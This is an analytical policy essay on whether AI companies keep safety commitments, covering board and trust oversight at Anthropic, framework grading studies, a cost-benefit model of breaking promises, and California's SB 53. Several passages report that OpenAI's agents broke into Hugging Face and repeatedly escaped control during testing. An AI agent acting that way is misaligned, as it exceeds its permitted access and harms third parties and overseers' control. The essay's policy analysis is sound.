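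A board relies on what its executives tell it, so Anthropic's directors should worry about the August report just as OpenAI's directors worried about Altman's assurances in 2023. There is no evidence that Anthropic's executives meant to mislead anyone, and progress may have sped up after they wrote the report. But if the directors and trustees had only the company's account that summer, they would have thought they had more time than they did.

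Bringing in METR is a partial remedy, and to its credit, Anthropic gave METR data that few companies share. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the public has to trust METR's conclusion without seeing that evidence. The trustees could check the conclusion themselves if Anthropic showed them the unredacted version.

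### Amodei's calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as less ambitious. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but the rest of the plan had to wait until the whole industry took part. Mowshowitz also reports that, in the filing, Anthropic describes AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

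Amodei went further on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading. He announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model reliably do what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

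He also announced that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, though smaller-scale research would continue.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI might advance, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. The postponement is so much shorter because researchers can keep testing ideas on small models while the large run waits, and other developers do not stop. The estimate covers only timing, and six weeks of security work could still make the next model harder to steal.

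The delay is better evidence that Amodei was willing to act than that anyone could have forced him to. He announced it in an essay under his own name, and neither the board nor the trust is known to have asked for it. His directors may still have pressed for it in private, since a chief executive would naturally announce such a delay himself. But if they did, saying so would have done Anthropic little harm and would have helped to answer doubts about the trust.

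The timing supports one part of the company's case for its structure. A newly listed company announced that it would slow its main line of work, and shareholders who disliked the idea could not vote it down. But they and the public would also have had no way to object if Amodei had announced in January that the delay was over even though the security work was unfinished. Only the board, backed by the trust, could then have stopped him.

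### How the press described the trust

News reports before the filing tended to present the trust as being in charge. The headline of *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), published five days before the filing, called it "the trust that controls its board". The next day the Wall Street Journal, in a German version published by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust as opaque and able to fill the board and block important decisions.

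The second claim needs a qualification that readers did not get. The trust had to consent before its special share could be converted into an ordinary one, which protected its own position, but it could not directly veto a product launch.

Once the filing was public, attention moved to the founders, partly because the filing set out their votes officially for the first time. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reported that nobody would be able to outvote Amodei and six other people. KSL's report covered both the trust and the founders and explained how the company had insulated itself from investors. A reader who saw only the headlines might have concluded one week that a trust ran Anthropic and the next that seven people did. Popular AI avoided this confusion by explaining that the trust's and the founders' powers apply to different votes and cannot be added together.

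By the day of the listing, press coverage had shifted to the money. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) led with the valuation, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* led with the rising share price and the record $81.3 billion raised. Stokel-Walker, the exception, asked who could refuse to release a dangerous model and reported that the prospectus left this unclear.

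## Do AI companies keep safety commitments that slow them down?

AI companies have mostly kept the safety promises that were easy to keep, such as describing what their models can do. There are few public cases of a company holding back a product because it had promised to, and some companies have weakened such promises instead. The clearest example of a company keeping a more demanding promise is OpenAI's slowdown of its Astra model in August 2026, which its own rules required.

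### When keeping a promise pays

Safety promises by AI companies face what economists call a commitment problem. A company gives up nothing when it promises to hold back a dangerous model. Years later, it may have a finished model, worrying test results and a rival about to launch. By then it has already had the good publicity from the promise, and keeping it would mean delaying its own release while the rival goes ahead.

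A company that cares only about money keeps its promise if

*pL* > *G*

where *G* is what it would gain by releasing early, *p* is the chance that someone detects the breach and punishes it, and *L* is what the punishment would cost.

Suppose a company has promised six weeks of safety tests before every release, and skipping them would earn it an extra $60 million. Outsiders would detect the breach half the time, and customers or the authorities would punish 40 per cent of the breaches they knew about. The probability of punishment, *p*, is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. Punishment would cost the company $200 million in lost customers, departing staff and legal bills, so the expected loss is $40 million. The company skips the tests because this is less than the $60 million it would gain.

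The table changes one thing at a time. All the figures are invented, with money in millions of dollars.

| Change | *p* | *L* | *pL* | *G* | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 200 | 40 | 60 | Broken |
| Outside auditors detect every breach | 40% | 200 | 80 | 60 | Kept |
| Protected whistleblowers raise detection to 80% | 32% | 200 | 64 | 60 | Kept |
| The law adds a $1 million fine | 20% | 201 | 40.2 | 60 | Broken |
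| The law adds a $300 million fine | 20% | 500 | 100 | 60 | Kept |
| A rival is about to launch | 20% | 200 | 40 | 150 | Broken |
| Rivals must run the same tests | 20% | 200 | 40 | 30 | Kept |

Auditors and whistleblowers make detection more likely, but they can't make customers or prosecutors act on what they find. Even perfect auditors raise *p* only to 40 per cent here, which would be too little against a rival's launch because $80 million is less than $150 million.

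Rivals can also reduce *L*. Customers who want to punish a careless company need a more careful one to buy from, so if every developer is careless, they have little reason to switch.

The condition leaves out sincere motives. Several people who run AI companies say they fear the technology, and an executive who sincerely fears it will count the harm from a bad release as a loss even if nobody could trace it to the company. The condition also treats a company as a single person, but an executive whose reputation depends on the launch date may gain personally from a breach that shareholders pay for.

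It also assumes that outsiders can tell when a company has broken its promise. A company that promised only to "consider" a delay can hardly break that promise, and one that rewrites its promise before the launch may avoid any punishment.

### What the written policies promise

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of that wording, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies for the research group SaferAI, scoring each from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it.

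Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8. The researchers deliberately set a high standard, but the low scores were also partly a matter of choice, because a company that copied the best practices found among the 12 companies would have scored 54 per cent.

OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90 per cent for board oversight, Anthropic scored 25 per cent, and the other nine companies scored 10 per cent or less. OpenAI's framework names its Safety and Security Committee and allows the board to reverse a decision. Naver's framework gives the final say to the board or its risk committee. Anthropic's directors approved changes to its policy and received reports on each model's dangers and safeguards, but the policy named no risk committee.

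Anthropic's 25 per cent understates its oversight somewhat. The company scored 75 per cent on a separate criterion for a body outside the board, because its policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the same reports. Its board has since gained a safety and risk committee.

Stelling and colleagues found that chief executives mostly had wide discretion over whether to go ahead, without enough challenge from the board. This was partly true even of the highest-ranked companies. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership "responsible for all final decisions", including accepting any remaining risk, so the board has to step in if it disagrees. Anthropic's framework left the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer.

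The companies' promises to stop were also weak. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50 per cent, for having a clear policy of halting work when their safeguards fell short. Under xAI's policy, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it judges the risks "material and unjustifiable", which would make a breach hard to prove.

These scores rate companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short policy would score lower than one that ignored an excellent policy. For example, xAI's framework scored 75 per cent for promising to publish risk information, which put it among the four best. But in July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer reports test results, even though it had committed to sharing them.

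Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which still contained the promise to pause that the company dropped in February 2026, so its score does not reflect that change. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were generous.

xAI and Google DeepMind both rewrote their safety frameworks while the researchers were working. xAI's February 2025 draft listed specific capability levels that would trigger safeguards, but the final version in August omitted them. Grok 4, released between the two versions, had exceeded the draft's levels for hacking. The draft was not binding, but an outsider who relied on those levels would have been misled about what xAI would do. Google DeepMind's framework had said the company "will" update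 its safety case for a model, and the new version said it "may" do so if necessary.

Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether such changes came from lessons learned or from weakening commitment, because neither company explained them. Anthropic did publish its reasons for dropping the pause. That was more honest than changing the policy silently, but it gave outsiders nothing more to enforce.

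### Promises kept and broken

Studies of what companies do are rarer. The best is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. The researchers broke these down into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored every question separately, agreed on about 76 per cent, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

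The average company satisfied 53 per cent of the 30 questions. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, or 25 questions, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored 13 per cent.

Companies kept many of these promises. All 16 reported what their models could do, and 15 told users what not to use them for. The eight that make audio or images scored an average of 84 per cent for helping people identify AI-generated content. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave a US government institute access to their models so it could assess the risks.

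Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17 per cent and eleven companies at zero. Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores they report fit the lower one. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reason not to disclose its security measures.

Few of the 30 questions concern anything that would slow a company down. Every company told customers what its models can do, probably because that is ordinary marketing. The question most relevant to delaying a launch was whether a company gave its trust and safety team enough resources or authority. OpenAI, which scored highest overall, did not pass. Only Google and Inflection did, partly because they had built safety assessments into their launch process.

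The study also can't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, since companies might have done much of this anyway. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend that future signatories publish what they did differently.

The commitments made in Seoul in May 2024 bear more directly on speed. Twenty companies agreed to publish frameworks and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their own thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories. Stelling and colleagues count 12 published frameworks, which is consistent with eight missing, and name six companies that had not published one, including the French company Mistral.

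Publishing a document is the easy part of the Seoul agreement, so 12 of 20 companies doing it is a mediocre result. Neither work tests the hard part, which is how a company acts when a model exceeds its threshold. Testing that would require finding such a model, and the company itself usually decides whether a model has exceeded the threshold.

In both of the public cases, the company broadly did what it had promised. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in 2025, although it had just narrowed the security standard. OpenAI slowed Astra in 2026.

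The Astra case is the stronger evidence because OpenAI gave up time and computing power for it. But it came weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when regulators and reporters were watching closely, so *p* and *L* in the model were both unusually high. OpenAI may well have slowed down out of real concern, but a company that cared only about money might have done the same.

Late safety reports are easier to document. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without publishing a model card, because it regarded the release as experimental. Google published the card weeks after the launch. People were therefore using the model before outsiders could check whether anyone had skipped a test, though the delay did not prove that anyone had.

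The public record is probably biased in both directions, because outsiders don't see the models that a company quietly held back or the safety tests that it rushed or dropped. How much a company talks about safety also doesn't show whether it keeps its commitments. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted 64 uses of "safe" or "safety" in OpenAI's web articles from 2022 and 687 in those from 2024. OpenAI faced serious complaints about its safety processes during that period.

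### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some frameworks allow a company to lower its standards if a competitor does so first. Anthropic's 2025 policy stated that the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival had released an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own model would then add little to the risk. The company promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

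Some AI companies' safety commitments can depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it judge its safeguards against competitors' practices. In 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds compared with rivals' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a second model with the same ability might not count.

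The argument for these clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little if the danger already exists elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, adds that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

Whether a company can excuse a release by saying that a rival did it first depends on the danger. If a rival's model already gives anyone a complete recipe for a poison, a second model with the same recipe changes little. But many risks add up, and for those the excuse is poor. Suppose each of two models independently has a 1 per cent chance a year of escaping its developer's control and causing a disaster. Releasing the second nearly doubles the total risk, from 1 per cent to 1.99 per cent.

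The clauses also allow weak safeguards to spread. If one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, a second may match them, and a third may then compare itself with both. Each company follows its own policy, so there is no breach to punish. Stelling and colleagues do not report a case of a company invoking such a clause, so this is still a prediction. But when Anthropic replaced its policy in 2026, it gave its rivals' pace as a reason for dropping the promise to stop.

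### What the law can enforce

California was the first American state to give these policies legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm ZwillGen explains that the strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a frontier safety framework. They can face a civil penalty for not following it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

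The law makes several other things enforceable:

- Developers must publish a report when they release a new model. For large developers it covers the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and any part outside evaluators played, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).
- Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following their frameworks. There is an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.
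- Employees may report serious dangers or breaches to the Attorney General, a federal authority or their managers, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains.
- Large developers must offer an anonymous way to report problems and must brief their officers and directors every quarter, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation.

The quarterly briefing could matter more to a board than the fine. If shareholders sue directors over their duty to monitor safety, a briefing makes it harder for the directors to claim they never knew of a warning.

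California's SB 53 does not require a company to hold back any model or to promise that it would. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the result "disclosure of intentions". An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have banned some deployments and required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

A company can also change its framework, but it must publish and explain any material change within 30 days, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). It might therefore be able to weaken a safeguard, launch the model the next day, and disclose and explain the change a month later, though a judge might not accept that. The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague promise is harder to break.

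The framework the state can enforce may also differ from the one the public knows. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also wrote a separate one. The ban on misleading statements could still cover statements in a company's better-known policy, provided they are about catastrophic risk.

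Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million per violation to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The company in the worked example would have to commit 60 violations before the fines matched what it gained by skipping its tests. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so *p* also depends on how much time and evidence that office has.

The European Union's rules could be tougher. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Those frameworks must meet criteria that the company did not write. The Act also allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with sales of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, the larger fine in the table.

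California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on older law. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk may help explain why the complaint doesn't cite it. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains that the law concerns disasters on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

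No court has ruled on these allegations yet. If California wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models.

The case also shows how hard a breach can be to detect. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is right, even an office that can legally demand documents struggled to find out what had happened.

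### Can only governments slow companies down?

In September 2026 the heads of the largest technology companies disagreed openly about whether AI companies need government involvement to move at a safe pace, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that every laboratory already has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace, partly because it faces "significant liability" for harm. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia thought that market forces made new laws unnecessary. Amodei wanted governments to help companies coordinate, while OpenAI supported mandatory national safety requirements.

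Zuckerberg's argument relies on *L* being large, but liability deters a company only if someone can trace the harm to its model. Huang's argument works for defects that customers notice, but it is much weaker for harm to strangers, because the customer who bought the model may be satisfied with it.

The best argument for government regulation is that a rule can bind every developer, whereas a board can't stop a rival's launch even if it dismisses its own chief executive. Companies would lose less by waiting if their rivals had to wait too. They could try to reach the same result by agreement, but competitors who jointly hold back products may break antitrust law. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman welcomed federal standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

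Altman had a point, because companies have slowed down without a government order. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified to two formal delays. OpenAI later paused training for two weeks, and Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks.

Governments also depend on people inside the companies. Staff see a bad test result first, and a board committee could act on it within days, while California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face. A government may not want a slower pace either. ABC News describes President Trump's opposition as one of the obstacles to slowing down, along with competition from China and the pursuit of profit.

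But the delays whose length is public lasted only weeks, and nobody has shown that a rival took a large share of the company's customers in the meantime. A year's delay would be much harder to sustain, because the company would have to watch competitors sell better models while its directors kept resisting investors and staff. No AI company is known to have done that. Probably only government can hold companies back for that long, though SB 53 would not do so.

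Some proposals combine outside rules with the companies' own knowledge. Hassabis suggested an industry-funded standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Elon Musk proposed giving competitors a week or two to examine each new model before its release. Competitors would have the skill and motive to find problems, though they would also have a motive to exaggerate them.

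Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, including desks, badges and company laptops. Evaluators working inside a company would be much more likely to notice a skipped test than a regulator reading a published report. But this promise is also voluntary, and a company could revoke the evaluators' access just when they had found a problem worth delaying a launch for.
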